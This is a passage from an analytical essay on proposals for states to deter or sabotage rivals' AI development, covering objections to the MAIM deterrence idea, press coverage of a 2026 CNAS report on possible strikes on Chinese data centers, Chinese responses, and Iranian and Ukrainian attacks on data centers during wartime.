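Rehman and his RAND colleagues raised an objection that making the threat more credible would not resolve. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a country would lose "essentially the same" by halting its own AI program as by having it sabotaged. In the example, giving up would therefore also mean a loss of 40. Racing is then the better choice unless the rival's sabotage is certain to succeed, because the worst outcome is the same loss the country would take by giving up.

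If holding back brought a benefit worth 20, such as access to shared AI or a reliable promise of security, the threshold would fall from 71% to about 57%. A reward can therefore make up for a weaker threat, and it doesn't cause mistaken strikes.

The promise is hard to make believable. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe how advocates of racing see the problem. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so the United States and China both race, although both would prefer that neither did. They reject this view, partly because a country's own conduct affects whether its opponent races. They favor cooperation, "perhaps" with carefully designed deterrence. Delaney similarly thinks that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, the United States would probably escalate. A Chinese threat would be more likely to produce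 restraint if China accepted the same limits.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that countries "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". Patell and Guest (2026) object in *Demonstrating Restraint* that this overlooks the possibility of deliberately building trust. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if it had the power to.

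A public promise would help only a little. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if doing so seemed to benefit them, and a superintelligence could make the gains from breaking it enormous. A later president might also have different goals, or the same president's goals might change once domination became possible.

Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make domination difficult or impossible, though some would need technology that does not exist. One of the simpler ideas is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern an AI's behavior. Delaney describes a stronger version, in which the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build a replacement without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. Patell and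 Guest concede that full reassurance would be very hard if America were certain to gain such power. But its adversaries won't be certain, so partial reassurance may be enough to make war look worse to them than waiting.

Mazarr goes further and proposes the opposite of MAIM. He wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to back up the promise by hiding, dispersing and defending their AI infrastructure. He argues that MAIM inverts Cold War deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, and he fears that MAIM would turn the first strike into a policy. He and his colleagues wrote that its likely result is a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

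Hendrycks and Khoja think hardened, secret projects would cause the panic that Mazarr wants to prevent. Who is right depends on what the other country fears. Stronger defenses would reassure a Chinese government worried about losing its own data centers but alarm one worried about what was happening inside America's. As Mueller puts it, a country cannot "maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure".

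### Have developers or governments changed course?

There is little public evidence that anyone has slowed AI development for fear of sabotage. In July 2025, four months after Hendrycks and his co-authors published their proposal, the Trump administration released an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. Companies that expected an attack would have tightened their security, but in September Hendrycks and Khoja themselves described security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax".

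Mazarr reported in early 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to think the way MAIM predicts. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most accounts of Chinese official thinking described a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. A government that holds either view doesn't expect a sudden defeat, so it has little reason to threaten an attack or fear one. Mazarr added that this could change if a dramatic advance forced either side to consider that it might lose.

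Secret sabotage may already have happened, and a company that discovered it might well keep quiet. A large slowdown would be harder to hide, because investors and suppliers would notice if a leading developer stopped buying chips. In Mazarr's account, both countries were still investing at a breakneck pace.

The proposal's influence is easier to see in other analysts' recommendations. Mazarr explicitly offers his plan as an alternative to MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) also advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Delaney lists hardened data centers and dispersed training among the sensible policies for anyone who would rather see America race than submit to sabotage. MAIM asked countries to leave their AI projects exposed, and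 it has prompted several detailed arguments for protecting them. These are recommendations, and a company that followed them might have other motives, since spare sites and stronger security also protect against power cuts and theft.

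## How did the idea enter mainstream US strategy writing, and how did China respond?

Most analysts who debated MAIM in 2025 wanted to keep rivals from attacking each other's data centers. But in August 2026, Jacob Stokes urged American officials to start working out when they might attack a rival's data center. Stokes is deputy head of Indo-Pacific security research at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank that published his report, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He previously worked in the White House as a national security aide to then-Vice President Joe Biden, according to *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024) from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China.

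Strategists were already getting used to the subject. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) described a series of RAND exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. RAND and Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, had also commissioned the essays on the AGI race by Kreps and colleagues.

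*Data Center Warfare*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, looked at the problem from the defender's side. Most American and Chinese data centers are on home soil, which protects them from all but "the most aggressive strategic attacks". But if much of the economy came to depend on a few dozen giant sites, military planners would have to think about protecting them from sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional strikes.

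Stokes may or may not have taken the idea from this work. His executive summary and introduction do not mention Yudkowsky or MAIM.

### What Stokes recommended

Stokes asks readers to suppose that AGI exists or soon will, without predicting whether it will arrive. He considers four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. He ends with nine recommendations, ranging from diplomatic channels with China to programs that would cushion AGI's effects on society. The fifth is a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from building AGI. The sixth is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

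The report discusses military strikes only after its executive summary and introduction, in passages that the press made famous. According to the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, Stokes wants the government to consider whether diplomatic, espionage, cyber or kinetic measures could keep China from getting AGI first. The kinetic measures include strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before it is finished. Officials would have to decide which sites to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

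*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltrating its facilities or by cyberattack. He writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", but that bombing data centers with "conventional munitions", though possible, "would cross a major threshold" in US-China relations. MAIM's escalation ladder similarly places covert sabotage well below missile strikes.

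Most international lawyers would call a strike on an unfinished AGI preventive, and therefore illegal. The Post reports that Stokes considers stealing Chinese AGI justified "legally and normatively" because China has allegedly stolen so much American technology, but it reports no such argument for bombing.

The report also gives good reasons not to strike. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which sometimes "could prove unworkable". He finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese developers the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. If he is right, a strike would prevent a smaller loss than MAIM assumes, and a war would be harder to justify. He also warns that AGI may not emerge at a distinct or visible moment. If so, officials who had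 rehearsed the decision whether to strike might never know when to make it.

The word "laggard" can apply to either country. The Post cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States leads China in frontier models by a matter of months, and Stokes's scenario depends on a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps in robotics. Until then, China is the laggard, and a Chinese strategist could read the same list of options as advice on how to deal with the US data center in Abilene.

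Stokes went a little further at an online event on September 3. He said the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He compared this to how policymakers once learned about nuclear weapons and worked "backwards from the science to the policy implications".

This has some merit, because a government that has settled on a standard of evidence in advance is less likely to attack in a panic, and may find that it could never get good enough evidence. But an agency that has to work out what would justify a strike may come to think its job is to justify one. RAND's exercises also suggest that the result would depend heavily on the assumptions. Many participants would probably recommend force if the organizers told them that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world, and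 fewer would if the organizers started from Stokes's own doubts about this.

### From "consider" to "bomb"

The report attracted little notice in its first week. On September 2, CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a roundup of the center's work on Chinese AI, presented it as a study of "the choices and risks" facing both countries and did not mention strikes. Two days later, the Post ran a story headlined "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first". In *Quick Luddite Notes*, ludditus copied the headline under the comment "Look who wants to start another war!"

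That headline was fair to the passages on force, but not to the report as a whole. The story's first sentence was a little stronger, describing the United States as preparing for scenarios in which "extreme measures must be taken". Stokes's exercise was partly meant to find out whether any such scenarios existed.

Other outlets dropped "consider" within hours. The AI-generated entry in the monitor of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, was titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). Wilkins kept "consider" in his headline but wrote that it was "time" to do so, and his first sentence summed up the idea as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". He also quoted Stokes's remark about nuclear weapons directly after the line about bombing. In the Post's story, the remark follows the advice to assess intelligence,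 so Wilkins's readers could easily think Stokes was talking about how to carry out the bombing.

A week later, *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026), on the German site WinFuture, said that the United States "should" bomb China's AGI data centers. The same day, the headline of a TechRadar story, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026), attributed that command to a "Former Obama Admin Official". Stokes had left the Obama administration more than nine years earlier. The headline did not mention that he worked for a think tank, or that CNAS takes no institutional positions and leaves its authors responsible for their own views, as stated in reports such as *Tipping the Scales* (2025).

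Readers could also make the opposite mistake. One online commenter could not find Futurism's quotations in the report and called the coverage "pure propaganda", probably after reading only the summary and introduction. CNAS mentioned the exercise in the summary but the bombing only later, so readers could easily miss what the exercise might involve.

The exaggeration made the idea more widely known but also made it look worse. WinFuture and TechRadar presented it as ridiculous. An official who wanted to propose a strike on a Chinese data center would find the report more useful than the headlines about it.

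### A single critic

The Post also quoted William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Washington nonprofit Project on Government Oversight. He said a strike would risk "a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers", and that it would be "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centers because of how China "might or might not" use them in the future.

These are two separate objections. The first applies to any attack on China, whatever the reason, but not to an attack on a country without nuclear weapons. The second applies to every preventive strike. It doesn't depend on AGI being impossible or harmless, so Hartung, unlike some of Yudkowsky's critics in the AI industry, could keep it even if the technology turned out to be dangerous. He did not mention international law in the remarks the Post printed, but his second objection rests on the same concern as the legal rule against preventive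 force.

Hartung's phrase was repeated almost as widely as the proposal. The OECD's entry reported that the recommendation was "widely criticized as reckless", and a Chinese columnist wrote that several American strategists had opposed it. The columnist named only Hartung, as did the other accounts that named any American critic. Other Americans may well have objected, but the impression of an American outcry seems to come largely from Hartung's comments to a single newspaper.

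### Chinese commentators

Guancha's *"Extremely Reckless": US Think Tank Proposes Attacking Chinese Data Centers* (2026) appeared at 7:41 a.m. Beijing time on September 4. Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, credited the Post for the story and took its headline from Hartung. The Post had written that Stokes wanted the government to consider preventive strikes, but Guancha used harsher wording, saying he had gone so far as to threaten them. Two hours later, the portal China.com reposted the article in its military section under a more warlike title, *"Extremely Reckless": US Think Tank Proposes "Military Strikes" on Chinese Data Centers* (2026).

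Guancha objected that Stokes was using a technology nobody had built to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. It called this a serious violation of the basic norms of international relations and wrote that technological competition is no reason to declare war. Guancha acknowledged that a think-tank report is not a US government decision, which was more accurate than TechRadar's headline, but said that openly discussing military strikes on Chinese data centers still "poisons the atmosphere." Western critics of such writing make a similar argument.

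The next evening, the state-linked Shanghai news service Kankan News interviewed Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai AI Research Institute in a video titled *Rash Talk of Attacking Chinese Data Centers Shows America Is Getting Anxious* (2026). Peng said some Americans were "weaponizing" AGI by trying to contain it like nuclear weapons. He thought AGI would be the foundation of almost all future technology, much like the internet, and asked whether anyone would call the internet a weapon.

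Peng's comparison helps China's case because people who think of a data center as part of the internet will be slower to see it as a target. Stokes had compared only how policymakers should learn about the two technologies, but Kankan presented Stokes's remark as part of the argument for a strike. Whether an attack would be legal depends on how the particular data center is used, not on either comparison.

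The angriest reply came from Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper. In *If the US Strikes Chinese Data Centers, China Should Hit Back at Its Homeland*, Hu (2026) stressed that he was writing as a private citizen. He argued that readers should not dismiss Stokes as a lone fantasist, because people like him move between think tanks and government. Kurt Campbell, a founder of CNAS, later coordinated Asia policy at the White House. Hu also thought the United States had shown in Venezuela and Panama that it would use military force or political pressure to protect its economic position. He wrote that nobody could rule out an attack if Washington believed it could destroy China's data centers without China hitting back.

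Hu therefore wanted China to make its retaliation certain. He argued that it should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and attack American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, as well as the United States itself. He wrote that an intercontinental missile costs only a few hundred million yuan and that China could fit one with a conventional warhead. He also repeated his long-standing demand for more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. He said he did not want a war, and that hard-liners like Stokes should not dare even to think about bombing a Chinese data center.

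Within a day, a call to consider striking data centers had led to another call to strike them. Hu's has a better legal basis in one respect, because China would be responding to an armed attack that had already happened. But China could still lawfully target only military objectives, and an American data center in Japan or Singapore is on the territory of a third country. Using a conventional intercontinental missile, as Hu suggests, would also be dangerous, because American officers watching it approach could not tell whether its warhead was nuclear.

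Taiwanese media covered the two men together. i-Media's *US Think Tank Lists "Bombing Chinese AI Data Centers" as an Option* (2026) explained that Hu was saying what China should do. SET News's *Washington Think Tank Urges White House to "Consider Military Strikes"* reported that "China's retaliation" would reach the American homeland, and described an intensifying struggle between the two countries over military AI. No official on either side had said anything of the kind, but some of the coverage presented the suggestions of a think-tank analyst and a retired editor as the positions of two governments.

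Neither Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes nor the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* seems to have drawn a comparable response in China. In Yudkowsky's case, this may be because he did not single out China. That doesn't explain the reaction to *Superintelligence Strategy*, since Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in Time about threatening Chinese data centers. The stronger response may have come because a Hong Kong newspaper headline mentioned strikes on China alongside the words "former White House official".

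### Official silence

The Chinese government does not seem to have commented publicly on the report. The Chinese articles quote no one from the foreign ministry, the defense ministry or the embassy in Washington. Hu wrote that officials in both countries avoid discussing such a showdown in public, and gave this as a reason for private citizens like him to discuss it.

The foreign ministry commented on other AI issues in those weeks. On August 19, eight days before the report came out, spokesman Lin Jian objected to a reported American plan to stop countries from joining both American and Chinese AI initiatives (Dong and Sun, 2026, *Foreign Ministry: Firmly Opposed to Choosing Sides on AI*). On September 14, a reporter asked another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about American AI companies that had called China's AI development a threat. Guo answered that spreading such stories was in nobody's interest,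 according to China.com's *Foreign Ministry: Spreading AI Threat Narratives Serves No One's Interests* (2026). He could easily have brought up the bombing of data centers in his answer, but he is not reported to have done so.

Beijing's silence is weak evidence of anything, because governments rarely answer private writers. Beijing was also preparing to talk to Washington about AI that month, which gave it another reason to stay quiet.

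### The US–China talks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. According to i-Media, Reuters reported that the two governments were preparing their first formal dialogue on AI safety for mid-September, with AI-driven cyberattacks among the subjects. Trump and Xi were due to meet on September 24.

i-Media saw a contradiction between these plans and a report about military intervention. But Stokes recommends both. Earlier that year, Stokes and Remler (2026) had urged Trump to talk to Xi about military AI, arguing that successful talks would reduce the risk of a conflict between the superpowers and that failed ones would make China look unreasonable. *Superpowers and AGI* asks for diplomatic channels with China two recommendations before the scenario exercise. Stokes thinks rivalry and coordination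 will always be in tension, and that policymakers should manage this rather than choose one or the other. He did not expect much from the September talks. The best case, he said at the online event, was that the two sides would find them "constructive".

CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that AI safety belonged on the agenda of any high-level meeting with the United States, because the most serious risks of advanced AI cross borders and no country can manage them alone. Yudkowsky starts from much the same premise but argues for an international agreement backed by the threat of airstrikes.

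There is no public sign that the report affected the talks. The two leaders had agreed to them three months before it appeared, and none of the coverage in early September suggests that either government raised it or changed its plans because of it. Privately, a Chinese negotiator who had read Hu's column might have been more suspicious of American requests for information about Chinese data centers, since inspecting a site and bombing it require many of the same details. The column might also have given the negotiator more reason to reach an agreement.

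### Effects on the norm

The episode is good evidence that strikes on data centers have become respectable to discuss, at least among strategists. In 2023, reporters laughed at a question about Yudkowsky's essay, even though nobody had mentioned airstrikes. In 2026, a former White House adviser recommended a scenario exercise that might include bombing China, in the same list as help for displaced workers and better technical indicators. Much of the press treated the idea as crazy, but officials who commission such exercises are more likely to read CNAS reports than TechRadar.

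Stokes still acknowledges a restraint when he writes that bombing would cross a major threshold. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, feeling a need to mention a restraint shows that it still has some influence. But the restraint he describes is the danger of war with China, which Hu's answer reinforces by promising that the war would reach American soil. A restraint that depends on the victim's ability to retaliate protects China and the United States, but not a country such as the United Arab Emirates, which has large data centers and no nuclear weapons. The legal norm would protect all three. Among those who commented on the report, Guancha, a website rather than a government, came closest to defending that norm.

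There is less evidence for the other possible effects. Stokes asked for military planning and an assessment of the intelligence it would require, but no agency has publicly taken up either request. Hu used the report to call for China to arm itself faster, but he had wanted that for years. There is no sign that any Chinese developer slowed down for fear of an attack.

Hu also hoped that a Chinese think tank would publish its own proposals in reply to CNAS. If one does, and names American data centers as targets, analysts in Washington will be able to cite it as a reason for the exercise Stokes recommended.

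## Have data centers been attacked, and did the writing play a part?

Iran had been attacking data centers for almost six months when Jacob Stokes asked American officials in August 2026 to think about when they might bomb a rival's data center. Ukraine began attacking data centers in October. Both countries were at war, and neither said it was trying to stop dangerous AI.

### Iranian attacks in the Gulf

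The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in late February 2026. Before dawn on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division (Georgia Tech, *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*). Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to a company statement quoted in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems then damaged more of the equipment.

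AWS divides each region into availability zones with separate power and cooling, so that one zone can fail without stopping the rest. Iran knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE region, more than AWS had designed the system to withstand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Several large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions. In September, AWS told customers that it could not recover data held only at two of the damaged sites. Most customers had restored operations in other regions, Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

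DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* described the March attack as probably the first publicly confirmed combat strike on an American company's giant cloud data center. But according to Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets*, Iran had already hit a Microsoft data center in the Israeli city of Beersheba in 2025. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, justified that strike by saying Microsoft worked closely with the Israeli military and was "not merely a civilian entity".

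On March 31, 2026, the IRGC threatened 18 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Palantir. It said that from 8 p.m. the next day it would hit one company facility for every assassination in Iran. It told employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometer to evacuate. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* reproduced the list, which did not include Amazon, but an Iranian drone hit Amazon's Bahrain data center on April 1. The IRGC said it had "destroyed" the site, according to China Daily (2026).

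On July 21, the IRGC said it had again destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain, this time with cruise missiles. Amazon, Bahraini officials and American officials had not responded when Euronews published *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Three days later, Iran claimed another attack on the site, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran military says attacked US bases in Jordan, Kuwait*. Iran's repeated claims suggest that it had exaggerated the earlier damage, although Goldman (2026) wrote in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that satellite images showed the site was badly damaged.

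Goldman counted at least five data centers in the region that Iran or the United States had attacked by August. The United States attacked the one in Iran in response to the Iranian strikes.

### Ukrainian attacks on Yandex

On the night of October 7–8, 2026, Ukrainian drones started a fire at a Yandex data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. Millions of Russians use Yandex to search, pay, order deliveries and navigate. The attack followed a wave of Russian strikes (The Moscow Times, *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks*, 2026). The data center was at a machine-tool plant, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but the site stopped working completely (Meduza, *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers*, 2026).

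The next strike disabled several modules of a Yandex data center in Kaluga, and the company's shares fell about 4%, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). Over the weekend, drones shut down a third site, in Vladimir. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that Ukraine had by then hit three of Yandex's six Russian data centers and that Yandex's cloud platform was running in what the company called emergency mode. The following week, Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

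These attacks did more direct damage to AI development than Iran's did. Yandex trains AI models on three supercomputers, two of them at Sasovo. They use Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace, and Martin expects the losses to set Russian AI back further. Euronews headlined its report *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). But a university close to the Kremlin estimates that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China, so Martin thinks the strikes will make almost no difference to the global AI race.

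### The reasons the attackers gave

| Date in 2026 | Target | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | AWS sites in the UAE and Bahrain | The Bahrain site supported US military and intelligence work |
| April 1 | Amazon's Bahrain site | Retaliation for assassinations of Iranians |
| July 21 | Amazon's Bahrain site | Retaliation for the US bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant; Amazon's work for US military intelligence |
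| July 24 | Amazon's Bahrain site | Retaliation for the latest US attacks |
| October 8–11 | Three Yandex sites | Retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers |

A few days after the March attack, Iranian state media gave the military reason for hitting the Bahrain site. According to Georgia Tech's account, it is unclear whether Iran meant to hit that site at all, so the reason may have been a later excuse. But it is not absurd, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Sean Gorman, whose company works for the US Air Force, said the military keeps its classified cloud work at facilities in the United States, but he conceded that the strikes might have affected contractors' data.

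Iran probably had an economic motive too. It also attacked refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions, and Goldman describes its strategy as answering military strength with economic pain. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that Iran meant the March strikes to create doubts about the UAE's plans for AI infrastructure. If he is right, Iran wanted to hold back an AI project, but only because its enemies stood to profit from it.

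The IRGC came closest to calling AI itself a danger on March 31, when it said that American technology and AI companies were "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets". It was objecting to what it believed the companies were already doing to Iranians, not to the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Hendrycks worry about, which nobody has built. The list of 18 also included Boeing, Tesla and JP Morgan, which suggests that the IRGC was not trying to prevent a superintelligence.

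Benson (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that Kyiv gave retaliation as its reason for the strikes. He also described them as part of a wider campaign against infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on, and said the campaign had not previously included data centers. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy later suggested that the attacks had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, though others soon disputed this.

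No Iranian or Ukrainian official seems to have cited *Superintelligence Strategy*, the CNAS report or Yudkowsky's essay. The writing could still have influenced them, but each country had enough reason to attack without it. Iran was looking for American property within range, and Ukraine was responding to attacks on its own data centers.

### Rezaei's threat

Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and a former IRGC commander, has since threatened AI sites specifically. On October 12, Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026) reported his warning that Iran would strike American data centers and AI sites across the region if it were attacked again. He repeated the threat in an interview that CNN broadcast on November 30. Landymore's *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "This time we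 will also target artificial intelligence data centers," but is mostly about Americans who jokingly urged him to go ahead.

Rezaei was open about wanting to cause economic pain. Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026) quotes him telling CNN that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet". The Jerusalem Post's *Iran’s top security official threatens ‘economic crisis’ if US restarts war* reports that he predicted a "massive collapse" of the American capital market that would affect every family's savings. He spoke after peace talks had stalled, while the United States was still blockading Iran.

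Iran's threat is deterrence by punishment, and in some ways it is better designed than MAIM. Everyone would know if the United States restarted the war, while a rival might not notice that a company had automated its research. Iran has also shown that it will attack data centers. But the threat is meant to deter a war, so it would not apply if an American company trained a superintelligence.

Rezaei's prediction of a crash worse than 1929 is much less believable. Epoch AI judged that a long war posed a medium to high risk to data centers in the Gulf, but rated them as only of medium importance to the world's AI computing, below American data centers. Investors might panic out of proportion to the physical damage, but the attacks in March and July caused nothing like the collapse he described.

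Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, thinks the threat is also meant for the governments of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which Iran hopes will persuade the United States not to attack again. Krieg, whose remarks to Al Jazeera appeared in the Global Times, thinks Rezaei has identified a new class of strategic infrastructure that ties the Gulf's hopes of moving beyond oil to American technology. He does not expect the Gulf states to abandon those hopes, but he thinks AI investment there will cost more and companies will choose different sites.

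By December 5, Iran had not carried out the threat, and the United States had not resumed the full-scale war. There is no sign that the United States held off because Iran had. On November 29, the day before CNN broadcast the interview, President Trump said there should be no new attack on Iran until Israel had formed a stable government, a condition with no public connection to data centers.

### How governments and companies responded

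Reports of the attacks contain very few statements from governments about whether a data center is a legitimate target. This silence means more than silence about an essay would, but governments had much else to object to in both wars, including attacks on refineries and homes, and a government that condemned the whole campaign had no need to mention data centers separately. The United States was also in a weak position to object because it had hit an Iranian data center itself.

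Lawyers disagreed over whether the March strikes were war crimes. Trends Research, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, contrasted the attack, in which Iran used explosives to stop software, with Stuxnet, a piece of software that broke machines. It called for stronger international rules on military AI and better protection of digital infrastructure.

Amazon promised to replace its damaged equipment and advised customers to move their work out of the region. AWS chief Matt Garman told CNN, as reported by Egypt Independent, that he was as "bullish" as he had ever been about investing in the Middle East in the long term. In September, Microsoft pledged more than $10 billion for AI infrastructure in the region by 2030. Soliman had concluded in May that Iran's attempt to frighten off investors had failed.

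He may have judged too quickly. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was reconsidering its plan for a ten-square-mile AI campus, which it is developing with American companies. It was considering several smaller, dispersed data centers instead, with stronger air defenses and some facilities underground. Most of the investors had stayed, but the plans were changing as one would expect after a missile attack.

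Insurers have reacted too. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told Goldman that some clients were reconsidering whether to build and that some insurers were unwilling to take on certain risks. Even a company that finds coverage will have to bear part of the risk itself. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA regards data centers as giant warehouses full of expensive equipment and doubts that much can be done to protect them from bombs. Operators can keep copies of their data elsewhere, which saved most of Amazon's customers.

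Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) is a little more hopeful about defenses. It lists reinforced construction, underground halls, drone jammers and air defense systems, but warns that all are expensive and might fail against repeated swarms of cheap drones. It adds that a host government can't guarantee by contract that a data center won't be bombed. The paper is the first in a nine-month research project on which AI work the United States should allow abroad, and where. Vili Lehdonvirta, a professor of technology policy, suggested that cloud companies might one day buy their own air defenses, much as shipping companies arm themselves against pirates.

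The UAE is now considering the dispersed, buried sites that MAIM's critics recommended, because Iran has bombed data centers in the UAE. Such sites would make MAIM harder to carry out, since it depends on AI projects staying exposed.

### Did the essays contribute?

Someone could argue that war has changed the norm and essays haven't, because governments ordered the attacks, explained them in their own terms and prompted others to respond in kind. Kristian Alexander, a Gulf security analyst quoted by Forever Wars, said after the March strikes that "a theoretical scenario has become a concrete precedent". Goldman, a news reporter rather than an advocate, wrote in passing that Iran could "legitimately claim" data centers were military targets, which suggests that the idea had become ordinary, at least in wartime.

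But it is unclear how strong the old norm was. Physical attacks on data centers were almost unknown before 2026, perhaps because few countries at war had an enemy's valuable data center within easy reach. Iran's justification also leaves much of the norm intact. By claiming that Amazon worked for the American military, Iran accepted that an attacker needs a military reason and argued only that it had one. On Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory, disputes over whether a norm's conditions were met do the norm relatively little harm.

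Ukraine's stated reason may have a greater effect on norms about force. A country can claim retaliation whatever the data center is used for, and the 1977 Protocol on the law of armed conflict, which binds both Ukraine and Russia, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine might have had a military case for hitting Sasovo, since the data center was at a machine-tool plant, but it said it attacked because Russia had done the same. If that becomes the usual justification, each attack will become an excuse for the next. Neither the attacks nor this justification required any influence from writing about superintelligence.

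The case that the essays made data centers familiar as targets rests mostly on timing. Yudkowsky published his essay in 2023, and *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared almost exactly a year before the drones reached the UAE. Roman Kutuzov, a columnist for the financial site Oninvest, is one of the few commentators to connect the paper to the attacks. He noted that Hendrycks and his co-authors had optimistically called kinetic strikes unlikely, and then described the strikes on Amazon. He offered no evidence that anyone in Tehran knew of the paper, and he doubted that the United States or Israel would run combat AI on Amazon's commercial servers in Arab countries.

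Kutuzov also traced the idea back to a 1941 story by Robert Heinlein, in which an international patrol forbids every government to own a new superweapon and promises to destroy any that tries. This is close to Yudkowsky's treaty-enforcement strike, though the story predates electronic data centers. A military planner can come across an idea this old in many ways or think of it independently.

Iran's public statements do not use the vocabulary of the recent texts. They refer to assassinations, "espionage" companies and American military intelligence. The IRGC threatened AI companies in March, five months before the CNAS report came out, and Iran had been hitting ordinary cloud data centers since then. The shift to AI sites in Rezaei's threats was therefore not necessarily a response to the publicity around the report in September. Rezaei could have learned from the business press that Americans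 had invested heavily in AI.

The essays are more likely to have affected how outsiders understood the attacks than to have influenced the attackers. Within nine days of the first strikes, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported analysts' view that they signaled a new kind of war in which AI mattered more and more. Readers who had heard of MAIM could easily have seen the Amazon strikes as an example of it. But AI was constantly in the news by 2026, and journalists would probably have linked the strikes to AI even without the essays.

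A third view, which is mostly right, is that we can learn little from any of these attacks about prevention in peacetime. A country considering a preventive strike has to decide whether stopping an AI project is worth starting a war. Iran and Ukraine were already fighting, so hitting one more building added little to the danger they faced. They also didn't need to know what the chips were computing, whereas a government that feared a superintelligence would. And a state can accept data centers as targets in war but still reject any right to start a war over one.

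The practical lessons carry over better. Cheap drones disabled several large sites, and AWS still could not recover some of the data six months later. But most of its customers moved elsewhere, which fits MIRI's argument that a developer could recover from sabotage. The Gulf sites were within easy range of a hostile neighbor, unlike data centers in Texas or central China.

The wars may even have influenced the writing. Stokes published his report after Iran had attacked Amazon's Bahrain site several times, and suggesting that a data center be bombed must have seemed less strange than it had in 2023. If the Pentagon ever holds the exercise he recommended, its planners will have real damage reports and recovery times to use.

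## Does talk of state strikes encourage private violence?

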